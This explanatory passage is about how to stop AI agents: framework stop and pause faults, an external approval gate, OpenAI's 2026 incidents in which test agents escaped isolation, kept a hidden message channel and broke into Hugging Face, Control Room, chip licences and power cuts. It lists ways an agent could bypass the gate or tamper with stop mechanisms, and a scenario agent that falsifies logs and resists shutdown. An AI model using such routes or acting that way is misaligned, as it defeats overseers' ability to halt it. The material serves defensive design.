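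Cancelling can fail if the refund function is already waiting for the bank. The framework reports that it has cancelled the run, but the refund goes through a few seconds later. In Python this happens when the function runs on a separate thread, which the framework can't interrupt. Python's asynchronous functions did stop in the frameworks where Khan tested them, but asynchronous functions in JavaScript kept running. So whether the button works depends on how the refund function is written, which the engineer can't see when she presses it.

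A timeout can mislead her in the same way. For example, the framework stops waiting for a refund after ten seconds, but the payment goes through two seconds later. If she or the agent tries again, the customer is refunded twice.

| Framework | Acts during a pause | Repeats on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
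| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a separate thread | No |
| CrewAI | Offers only a review afterwards | Not tested | Yes | Action finishes first, then the timeout appears |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline from the surrounding program. OpenAI's kit doesn't allow a timeout on a function it can't interrupt, which seems the more honest design.

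Gaps remain in newer releases. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation and code of several frameworks and found that OpenAI's kit still doesn't stop uninterruptible functions. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that if an approval request stays on the screen after a stop and a colleague clicks "Allow" a minute later, the step may still run. A stop should therefore withdraw every open request. One stop test of the paper's harness also failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause, so a single successful test of a stop button is weak evidence that it works reliably.

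### With real models

Khan then let four real models choose the actions in three tasks that had tended to provoke the first fault. Each model did 300 runs in LangGraph. A consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. This happened whenever a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless one.

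The 18% rate is weak evidence about everyday use because Khan had picked the tasks that caused trouble and his test program put the consequential action beside the approval instead of after it. The experiment mainly measures how often models make such requests in parallel.

On more realistic work, the models seldom requested a consequential action, meaning one that changes something, in the same batch as another request. Khan ran GPT-4o and a Claude model on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations with shops and airlines. The models made 71 batches of requests that included a consequential action, and none of these also included a harmless lookup. Claude always requested consequential actions one at a time, while GPT-4o combined two or more in 9 of its 52 batches.

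But this is only a tendency, and it depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as publishing a new version of a program and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Paying a refund and emailing the customer are also independent actions. An outsider can also provoke the fault. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to pay a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and the pause held back none of those refunds.

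Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures. Some users had seen a run repeat itself or continue after cancellation. Nobody had reported an action taking effect during a pause, possibly because people who reject a request seldom check whether another action has already taken effect.

### A gate outside the framework

Frameworks can't fix the first fault without a tradeoff. Khan shows that when a step contains several parallel actions and a pause holds only one of them, a framework has three options. It can make all the consequential actions wait, which slows the agent down. It can let some through during the pause. Or it can require approval for each action from a component outside the step that keeps its own record of decisions.

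Khan built such a component, SoundGate, as a separate program. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code called a wrapper sends the gate the name of the run, the name of the action and whether it needs approval. The gate then applies five rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
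4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework may still restart a step or lose track of a thread, but the gate now blocks the late or repeated action, which is a form of fencing. Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate, and no action got through during a pause. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript and required no changes to the frameworks.

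Developers still have to name the actions carefully. A name such as "refund for order 5512" lets the gate recognise a repeat. If the program generates a new name for each attempt, the gate will release the refund again. If two different refunds share a name, the gate will block the second one.

They also have to decide which actions need approval, because the gate holds individual actions rather than the whole run. The ticket company would have to mark both the refund and the email. If it marked only the refund, rule 5 would release the email while the engineer was still deciding about the refund.

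The gate also cannot stop an action it has already approved. As with a lease that the agent's own program checks, the wrapper can get permission, freeze, and then pay the refund after the engineer has cancelled the run. Zhan and colleagues use a safer arrangement, in which the agent never holds the credential for a device. Instead, a gateway checks each command again just before sending it to the device, and no stop command can take effect between the check and the sending.

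Cancelling one run may not be enough if other agents have already used its results. Zhan and colleagues tested this on a running smart-home service, where one agent produced a faulty schedule and another used it to control a desk lamp. Blocking the schedule after the second agent had read it prevented none of the 13 wrong lamp commands that went out with no intervention. Stopping both agents prevented all 13 but left users without an assistant. The researchers' system records what each agent has read so that it can block only the affected actions.

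### What is proved and what is tested

Khan wrote a model of the gate's rules and used software to prove that the gate never releases an action twice and never releases a rejected action or anything from a cancelled run. One proof covers any number of runs and actions. A separate search checked every order of events for up to four runs with three action names each, about 75 million states, and found no violation.

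These results are about the model, not the program a company would install. To check that the two behave the same way, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both, and the results always matched. If they differed once in four million operations on average, the chance of seeing no difference would be only 5% (e⁻³). He also compared them in all 729 possible states of a very small case, and tested the real program in three short scenarios, under every order in which two threads could reach it.

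Random tests revealed that the gate would release a held action if the wrapper resent it marked as not needing approval. If a person later approved the action, the gate would release it a second time. Khan fixed this fault and another that the model had revealed. The proofs don't cover the operating system, the network connection or the standard code libraries, although the gate released nothing in response to 180,000 malformed messages.

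The gate adds little delay. A request takes about 53 microseconds if the gate keeps its records only in memory. If it writes each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash can't erase a cancellation, a request takes about 10 milliseconds, and the gate can handle up to 12,000 requests a second. A thousand refunds a minute is about 17 a second. In 20 τ-bench conversations, which lasted around 37 seconds each, the gate released all 20 legitimate writes. If the gate is down, the wrapper refuses every action.

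### Nothing may go around it

The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the gate. Computer scientists use the term "complete mediation" for the condition that every action must do so. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act.

Forgetting a single tool or giving the agent a command line breaks this condition. With a command line, the ticket agent can send a payment request to the bank without using the refund tool. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor where data enters and leaves the computer, since a monitor at the level of tools detects only the actions an agent declares.

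A gate's coverage is easy to overestimate. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for AI agents, claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system went through a check. A later automated count found 59 paths, 43 of which went through the check, and the author withdrew the claim.

Khan's strongest protection uses the operating system to block every network connection except the one to the gate. A tool that somebody forgot to wrap then produces an error the first time it runs, instead of silently bypassing the gate. A tool could still write to a file that another program acts on, so he also limited access to files and communication within the computer. He tried three channels, and a test tool escaped through all of them without these limits and through none with them.

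A tool that can reach only the gate can't reach the bank, so in a real service a trusted program on the other side of the gate would have to send the refund. The bank credential should also be kept on that side.

### If the agent maintains the gate

A US government security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires this kind of checkpoint to be tamperproof, to check every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test. SoundGate is small, and the network block can make it hard to bypass. Whether it is tamperproof depends on who administers it, and the agent administers it at the ticket company.

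| What the agent controls | How it can get a refund past the gate |
|---|---|
| The wrapper | Mark the refund as not needing approval |
| The names of runs | Carry on under a new name after a cancellation |
| The approval key | Approve its own refund |
| The gate's program | Install a version that releases everything |
| The server's network settings | Connect to the bank directly |

Khan doesn't claim to protect against these cases. He assumes that the wrapper is honest, nobody has compromised the approver, and the gate is trustworthy. If the agent replaces the gate during an update, his proofs still hold for the original gate but don't cover the new one.

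Even an agent that isn't hostile can end up running under a new name after someone cancels its run. Cancelling blocks only that run, and a recovery routine that restarts the agent will normally begin another, which the gate would let through. To prevent this, the ticket company would need an extra rule that only a person, or a separate program that people control, can register a new run with the gate.

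To approve a refund, the approver's program calculates a code from a secret approval key, the names of the run and the action, and the decision. The gate repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the results. The key therefore has to be on the gate's server too, and an agent that can read it there can forge an approval that looks genuine in every log. A digital signature would be better because the gate would need only the public key, which can check approvals but not create them.

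The ticket company should therefore run the gate on a separate computer that the agent has no password for, and require several people to sign each update to it. The gate, not the wrapper, should decide which kinds of action need approval. After every change to the agent's server, the engineer can try to send a one-cent refund from that server without going through the gate. If the bank pays it, the agent has a way around the gate.

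## OpenAI's slow stops of 2026 and its Control Room

OpenAI has a harder version of the ticket company's problem, because some of the agents it trains and tests are skilled at breaking into computers. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and OpenAI didn't realise until a week after the break-in ended. In September, a training run continued for two and a half hours after an alert. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that is meant to halt a research job within 35 seconds.

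### Signals without a stop in July

In July, the agents were taking a hacking test for which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both limits. They left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, during an earlier training run. One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later in May, but the leaders responsible for the response in July didn't know about the message channel.

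On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the hacking test and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and nobody gave the command to stop it.

The server broke down on 4 July under the agents' traffic. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account on it. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the messages. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents were exchanging messages again by a different method.

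The engineers had repaired a real fault, but they restarted without understanding everything that had happened, as Petro Rabigh did after its first shutdown. Wiping the messages also didn't change the model. OpenAI notes that the agents that reopened the channel had been trained while the first channel was available. They may have learned to look for such channels, in which case cleaning the server would not have been enough to stop them.

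The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July about unusual account activity led OpenAI to the hacking test, and on 20 July it linked the intrusion to its own agents. By then Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials the agents had taken.

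On 19 July, agents also gained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's own research servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached credentials for the service that manages accounts and permissions, and set up connections that may have exposed part of the research environment to the internet. Like the ticket company's agent, an agent with such rights might be able to change whatever staff would use to end the test.

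OpenAI then stopped the hacking tests and blocked them from starting again. Its staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July they had reported that every job using this family of models was shut down, but the report relied on an incomplete list of jobs. On 29 July they shut down one more version of the model, which they had missed because it was producing little traffic.

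### Thirty minutes to decide

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a rule for serious alerts. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

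The new rule applies the fail-closed principle to people by having them stop a run when in doubt. Under it, the staff on call need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it.

OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in training by trial and error. For Astra, which was still in development, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so it would be an obvious thing for a company under pressure to save money to cut.

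The 30 minutes start when OpenAI pages staff, not when the agent takes its first wrong step. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitoring detects something, so an hour could pass before anyone orders a pause, even if everybody meets the targets. The rule also depends on people answering. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it was working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

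According to the same report, the new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but detecting the July incident is an easy test because OpenAI had already studied it closely and used it to improve how its monitors recognise such behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert on 27 June.

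### Two and a half hours in September

On Sunday 20 September, an agent in a training run that should have had no access to the public internet began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run didn't stop automatically, though OpenAI had expected it to. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's incident report.

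TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) describes this as a failed kill switch. The automatic stop failed, but the manual stop worked once somebody used it, as happened at Salem.

Stan gives no cause for the failed automatic stop or for the long delay after the alert was acknowledged. The delay is harder to understand than the technical failure. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, a mistake that a separate confirmation would have corrected. Or staff may have tried to end the run and found it difficult.

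The remedy depends on the cause. If the monitoring never sent a stop order, OpenAI has to repair the monitoring. If the order named the wrong job, OpenAI needs a better list of jobs. If the order arrived but the run continued, something outside the run has to enforce the order. Control Room would help most in the last case.

The 30-minute rule was a month old by then. If it applied to this alert, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier, unless they had shown the alarm was false. A written rule evidently wasn't enough to ensure a quick stop.

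OpenAI afterwards paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the security upgrades that followed the July incident as insufficient. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a kind of manual reset, but OpenAI itself decides when it has met the condition. The company also said it would not resume training the model involved in the September incident.

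### How Control Room stops a job

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says there is "no single plug to pull" because large AI systems run on many computers at once. But every research job has to get the model's output from an inference engine, the software that runs the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that uses this shared point to track and stop jobs.

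凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, explains the steps:

1. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission to run.
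4. If the job is on record as stopped, the engine refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the permission check stores recent answers temporarily in a cache, so the engine doesn't have to contact Control Room for every request. If the cache stored a "yes" just before the stop order, the job can keep using that answer until it expires, much like a short lease. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants stops to be immediate.

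A model may also take longer than 35 seconds to write a single answer. If the engine checked permission only when a request arrived, such an answer could run past the limit. To prevent this, the engine would have to cut the answer off partway through.

OpenAI says that Control Room connects every research job that uses a model's output, including training, tests and data processing. 凤凰网 reports that the fail-closed mechanism, which stops jobs if Control Room fails, covers all research on the most capable ("frontier") models, and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. Both accounts can be true if Control Room already tracks every job but some would keep running if it failed. OpenAI's public services have a different architecture and their own arrangements for taking models offline.

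### What 35 seconds would have changed

The September figure of two and a half hours and the Control Room figure of 35 seconds measure different things, though the first is more than 250 times as long. The September figure covers everything from the alert to the end of the run, including the time people spent deciding. The Control Room figure starts only when somebody, or the monitoring system, has decided to stop the job.

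The table compares what happened in September with three ways Control Room might have ended the run. It assumes that Control Room works and takes the full 35 seconds. The last column shows how many false refunds the ticket company's agent could pay in the same time, at a thousand a minute.

| How the run ends | Time since the first question got through | False refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Staff end it by hand, as they did in September | 2 hours 42 minutes | 162,000 |
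| Staff take 30 minutes to decide, then use Control Room | 42 minutes 35 seconds | 43,000 |
| Staff use Control Room as soon as they acknowledge the alert | 15 minutes 35 seconds | 16,000 |
| The monitoring system orders the stop when the alert goes off | 12 minutes 35 seconds | 13,000 |

Once Control Room works as described, almost all the remaining time is spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Cutting the stop from 35 seconds to zero would prevent only about 600 more refunds, while raising the alert after six minutes instead of 12 would prevent 6,000. OpenAI would therefore gain more from faster monitoring than from a faster stop, though a fast stop also makes it less harmful to wait for better evidence.

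### Fail-closed, but only in part

凤凰网 reports that if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engines refuse all the requests it covers until it is back. An emergency stop circuit works the same way, since a cut wire stops the machine. Designing Control Room like this is a strong choice for a research company, because one fault could interrupt all the company's most important work. It also gives engineers a reason to make Control Room reliable, or to look for a way around it.

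But this protects only against the loss of Control Room itself. In the steps described above, a job keeps its permission until a stop order arrives. If the monitoring crashes, misses a problem or sends an order that gets lost, Control Room leaves the permission in place. The stop order works like the current that starts an inhibitor pump, which won't start if the wire is broken.

The stop that failed in September was automatic. If the monitoring never sent the order, Control Room would not have ended that run any sooner unless a person had stepped in. If each job ran on a lease that the monitoring system had to renew, the job would stop even when no order was sent, but every breakdown in the monitoring would also halt research.

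Tampering is also harder to detect than a crash. A crashed server gives no answer, which an engine can treat as a refusal. A Control Room altered to answer "yes" to everything would look healthy. The designers of the Triton malware allegedly wanted the safety controllers to appear normal in this way. Signed answers would help if the intruder couldn't reach the signing key.

### How independent is it?

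Control Room's best feature is that the check happens outside the job's own code. An agent could rewrite the program that sends its requests and still get no output if the inference engine refused them. Khan's gate for agent frameworks relies on a wrapper around each tool, which a developer can forget to add. Control Room avoids this problem because a job can't use its model without connecting to the inference engine.

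The job and the mechanism for stopping it may still share administrators, passwords or servers. In July, agents obtained administrator rights over research servers and reached credentials for the service where OpenAI stored its cloud secrets. If similar rights also gave access to Control Room or to the engines' software, an agent could switch off the check or add its own job to the approved list. OpenAI's technical report calls for security controls that are "robust and independent of one another", and Control Room needs that independence more than most other controls do.

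The monitors are a second possible common cause, since they are AI models too. If a monitor and the model it watches come from the same company and have learned from similar data, they may have the same blind spots, so the monitor might miss the agent's faulty reasoning. Simple checks that don't use a model, such as an alarm on any unexpected network connection, would be less likely to fail at the same time.

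OpenAI also expects models "to soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. If that work comes to include updating Control Room, OpenAI will have given its models the job that the ticket company should take away from its agent first. Models could still search Control Room for weaknesses and suggest repairs, while people approve and install the repairs.

### Questions an inspector would ask

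An inspector at a chemical plant would want to know who can change the shutdown system, who can restart the plant, and what the test records show. OpenAI's summary and the report in 凤凰网 answer these questions only in part:

| Question | What OpenAI has stated | What the summary and the news report leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change Control Room? | Engines refuse requests if someone tampers with it | Who approves its updates, and who can switch off the check in an engine |
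| Who can restart a job? | In August, OpenAI planned to clarify who approves restoration after an incident | Whether that person must be independent of the team running the job |
| What record does it keep? | It tracks research jobs centrally | Which times it records, and who could alter them |
| How does OpenAI test it? | In August, OpenAI planned automatic tests of its security controls | How often it tests a complete stop, and how often the stop fails |

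Control Room identifies jobs by number, so work that restarts under a new number may escape the old stop order, as with Khan's gate. In August, OpenAI was developing tools that could stop all jobs of a certain kind, such as all runs of one test. Such an order would also stop the restarted job, and it would have been useful in July, when the agents were spread over many separate runs.

The central list of jobs should make it easier to confirm a stop. With a complete list, OpenAI's staff could have found the overlooked version of the July model in minutes instead of days. The record should also show when each stop order arrived and when each engine last produced output for that job, to allow a review like the one American reactors need after a shutdown.

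OpenAI can test its stops more easily than a refinery can, because stopping a harmless dummy job costs almost nothing. If Control Room failed to stop one job in 100, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, or about 5% for 300 tests. So 300 successes in a row would be fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 100, which meets SIL 2 or better. At one test an hour, this would take less than two weeks. Evidence for a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests, or four months.

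The tests must include the monitoring, just as a plant tests its sensor and valve as well as its logic unit. A dummy job should misbehave in a harmless way to test whether the monitoring detects it. Even then, hundreds of successes under quiet conditions may not predict what happens when thousands of jobs are running and many alerts arrive at once. They also can't show how Control Room would perform against an agent trying to disable it.

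### What keeps running without the model

Control Room cuts off the model's output, but commands that a job has already sent may still take effect. In July, the agents left a small program on some of Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Cutting off the agents' output would have stopped them from sending new instructions, but the program would have kept running, and carried out any instructions still waiting for it, until somebody removed it.

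A complete stop therefore also has to close the job's network connections, withdraw its credentials and end any programs it has started.

Control Room also works only with inference engines that check with it. A copy of the model running on an engine that doesn't would keep producing output, however many stop orders OpenAI sent. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the model's files into restricted storage, deleted the other copies it had and began changing the encryption keys. These steps lower the risk of a stray copy but can't recall one that has already left. Stan notes that companies also run large models in data centres around the world, some of which they may not control. To stop a copy there, somebody would need to control its chips or their power supply.

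## Stopping at the chip and the power supply

Every copy of an AI model needs chips and electricity to run, whatever its software does. Stopping an agent at that level relies less on programs the agent could change. But chips and power lines usually serve many customers at once, so a shutdown can also cut off people who have nothing to do with the agent.

### A chip that needs permission

Large AI models run on accelerators, which are chips built for the huge number of calculations involved. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each accelerator. Each block lets its part of the chip work only while it has permission, much like a lease. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

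A block gets its permission in five steps:

1. It generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser agrees, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has hardwired into the circuit.
5. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.

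Every operation then uses one unit of the allowance, and the block stops doing its job when the allowance reaches zero. That job can be as simple as adding numbers, or sending data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If these small tasks fail all over the chip, the chip's results are useless.

Nobody can reuse an old licence, because the next nonce will be different. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵. Taking the chip apart doesn't help anyone forge a licence either, since the chip contains only the public key. A thief would have to disable thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The designers must make sure that no route through the chip avoids the blocks.

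Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then take up about 0.5% of an H100, an Nvidia accelerator with 80 billion transistors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 a tight limit once the blocks include tamper protection. But ten thousand blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5% of the chip.

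The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A recovery routine could restart the server, but its accelerators would do nothing until the authoriser issued new licences. This is the closest equivalent so far to the mechanic's padlock, as long as the authoriser doesn't grant requests automatically. The data centre can also stop the chips sooner by switching them off and on again once the authoriser has refused new licences, because this erases any remaining allowance.

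The allowance counts operations, not hours, so an agent can't extend it by setting back a clock. But a day's allowance lasts ten days on a chip that runs at a tenth of its normal speed, so the authoriser can't assume that a chip has halted just because a day has passed.

Petrie mainly wants to stop well-funded groups from unlocking large numbers of stolen or smuggled chips with laboratory equipment. An AI agent is more likely to attack the computer that signs the licences, or to deceive the people who run it. For the ticket company, securing the signing key would matter more than whether each chip has a hundred blocks or ten thousand.

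### Which parts exist

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed that AI chips run only with an "operating license". According to Axios, the institute acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Countries with access to such chips would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip.

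In a typical design of this kind, a single co-processor on the chip holds a certificate that a regulator periodically renews. This is simpler than Petrie's thousands of blocks, but an attacker needs to defeat only one circuit.

Ansari rates how ready 20 kinds of hardware control are, including the parts that a chip licence needs:

| Part | Readiness | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a customer's access to rented chips | In use | Cloud companies do this routinely, but it can't reach chips that customers own |
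| Proving which software a chip runs | Near-term for ordinary commercial use; needs research to withstand governments | The H100 checks signed firmware and can report on its own state |
| Counting operations securely | Needs research | The H100 has counters, but its firmware can access them |
| Off-switches in the circuits | Needs research | Detailed designs |
| Disabling chips remotely | Needs research, and politically speculative | Proposals |
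| Requiring several parties to approve a training run | Speculative | No prototype |

Firmware is the built-in software that operates a chip. The H100's security features protect cloud customers from one another, but they don't protect the chip from someone who has physical possession of it.

Some proposals slow chips down instead of stopping them. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation scheme that cuts an accelerator to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. That would make training a large model impractically slow. But if the ticket company's agent normally pays a thousand false refunds a minute and the chip is what limits its speed, it could still pay ten a minute.

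Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system for licensing chips by the number of operations they perform, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. Even if they started now, the whole process would take five and a half to eight years, and older chips would still be in use.

### How long a licence should last

As with other leases, a shorter licence allows a faster halt but causes more mistaken stops when the licence server fails. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection or to deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device carried to the data centre.

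Suppose the licence server fails four times a year, for four hours on average. Once in 20 years, something worse, such as a cyberattack, puts it out of action for three days on average. Assume that the chips run at full speed, that they keep their allowance nearly full, and that the lengths of both kinds of outage follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are long). With a licence of L hours, the number of mistaken stops per year is

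4e^(−L/4) + 0.05e^(−L/72)

The last column of the table shows how many false refunds the ticket company's agent could pay before its chips halted, if it paid a thousand a minute.

| Licence | Chips stop by mistake | Longest time to a halt | False refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 times a year | 1 hour | 60,000 |
| 6 hours | About once a year | 6 hours | 360,000 |
| 1 day | Once in 22 years | 1 day | 1.4 million |
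| 1 week | Once in 200 years | 1 week | 10 million |

Extending the licence from six hours to a day means the halt takes four times as long, but it cuts mistaken stops by a factor of about twenty. Extending it from a day to a week reduces mistaken stops by less and adds a longer delay, because a one-day licence already outlasts the short outages. A day would be a reasonable choice.

That is far too slow to protect the company's money, so its engineer would still need the bank to block the refunds. A one-day licence is better suited to stolen chips or a training run that takes months.

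Extra servers can make shorter licences practical, but if any one of three servers can issue a licence, a stop order that fails to reach one of them has no effect. Requiring signatures from two of the three prevents a single server that missed the order from keeping the chips running, and still lets them run if one server breaks.

### The plug in the wall

Cutting the power requires no new chips, so it affects old hardware as well as new. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut power to an AI system.

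They study a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that people can identify, and leave aside threats to civilisation, in which officials might ignore legal obstacles. A mid-sized company licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of them, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It also gives the company false logs. The model's developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines it runs on.

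Colgan and colleagues place a power cut last on a ladder of six responses, since it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the agent | The agent hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect the agent or withdraw its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud company | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
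| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

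A capable agent could defeat several of the six responses by deceiving or threatening the people in charge. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent opposing its shutdown would try to cause these failures together. The agent would then be a common cause of failure, so the six responses would not provide six independent layers of protection.

They identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The hardware is hard to find partly because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the data centres used for training.

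Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that electricity law doesn't provide for the urgent disconnection of an industrial site, or for a computing centre whose autonomous activity endangers people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere before a judge's order took effect.

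A court order to the data centre's operator seems more useful than one to the electricity company, because the operator can also switch off the backup supply. Local authorities could also secure some legal powers in advance. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities approve a data centre's energy supply only if they keep the right to reduce it or shut it off temporarily in an emergency. The institute has heatwaves and household supply in mind, so the condition would need rewording to cover a dangerous agent.

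### Off the grid but still running

Data centres are built to survive power cuts. According to *Dark Gigawatts*, a newsletter article, energy storage inside the newest servers responds within milliseconds and backup batteries in under a second. The batteries then supply power until slower equipment, typically diesel generators, takes over.

Colgan and colleagues report that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Several disturbances in Northern Virginia, the centre of the American industry, have had large effects. *What Happens To The Power Grid*, by da Costa, reports that 60 data centres using 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid at the same time in July 2024. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* reports that a substation fire in Loudoun County left data centres on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025.

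In July 2026, a power line fault in Ashburn made data centres switch briefly to their generators, and demand on the grid fell by more than 3,000 megawatts within seconds, a US record, as the Russian technology site ServerNews reported in *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). Someone watching only the grid's meters might have concluded that the computers had stopped. Confirming a shutdown therefore requires measuring power inside the building, between the batteries and the servers.

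The US government has asked for this kind of disconnection. During a heatwave that same month, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that households had more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). This would not have stopped an AI system, because the generators would have kept the data centres running.

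Some planned data centres won't have a grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt site that Amazon is developing in West Texas and one of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing nearby with Chevron. Both would run on their own gas-fired power, so an outside authority would need to control the gas supply or the on-site switches to cut their power.

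A switch can stop the servers reliably only if it sits after every source of power, as a conveyor belt's contactors do. In a data centre, that means between the backup batteries and the server racks. A person must be able to open the switch by hand, and the building's control software must not be able to close it again.

### Why the blunter stop harms more people

Authorities can intervene at several levels, including the software an agent uses, the network, and the chips and buildings. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that each level offers both narrow and broad actions. On the network, authorities can block one internet address or disconnect many. At the infrastructure level, they can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

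They recommend matching the action to the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial AI service, blocking the criminal's access may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its company's knowledge, organisations may have to coordinate several broader actions at once.

A narrow stop needs something that can distinguish the agent from everyone else, and this is usually software, which the agent might deceive or alter. A power switch can't make that distinction. It therefore can't be misled about which program to stop, but it stops all of them. At the ticket company, the choices might look like this:

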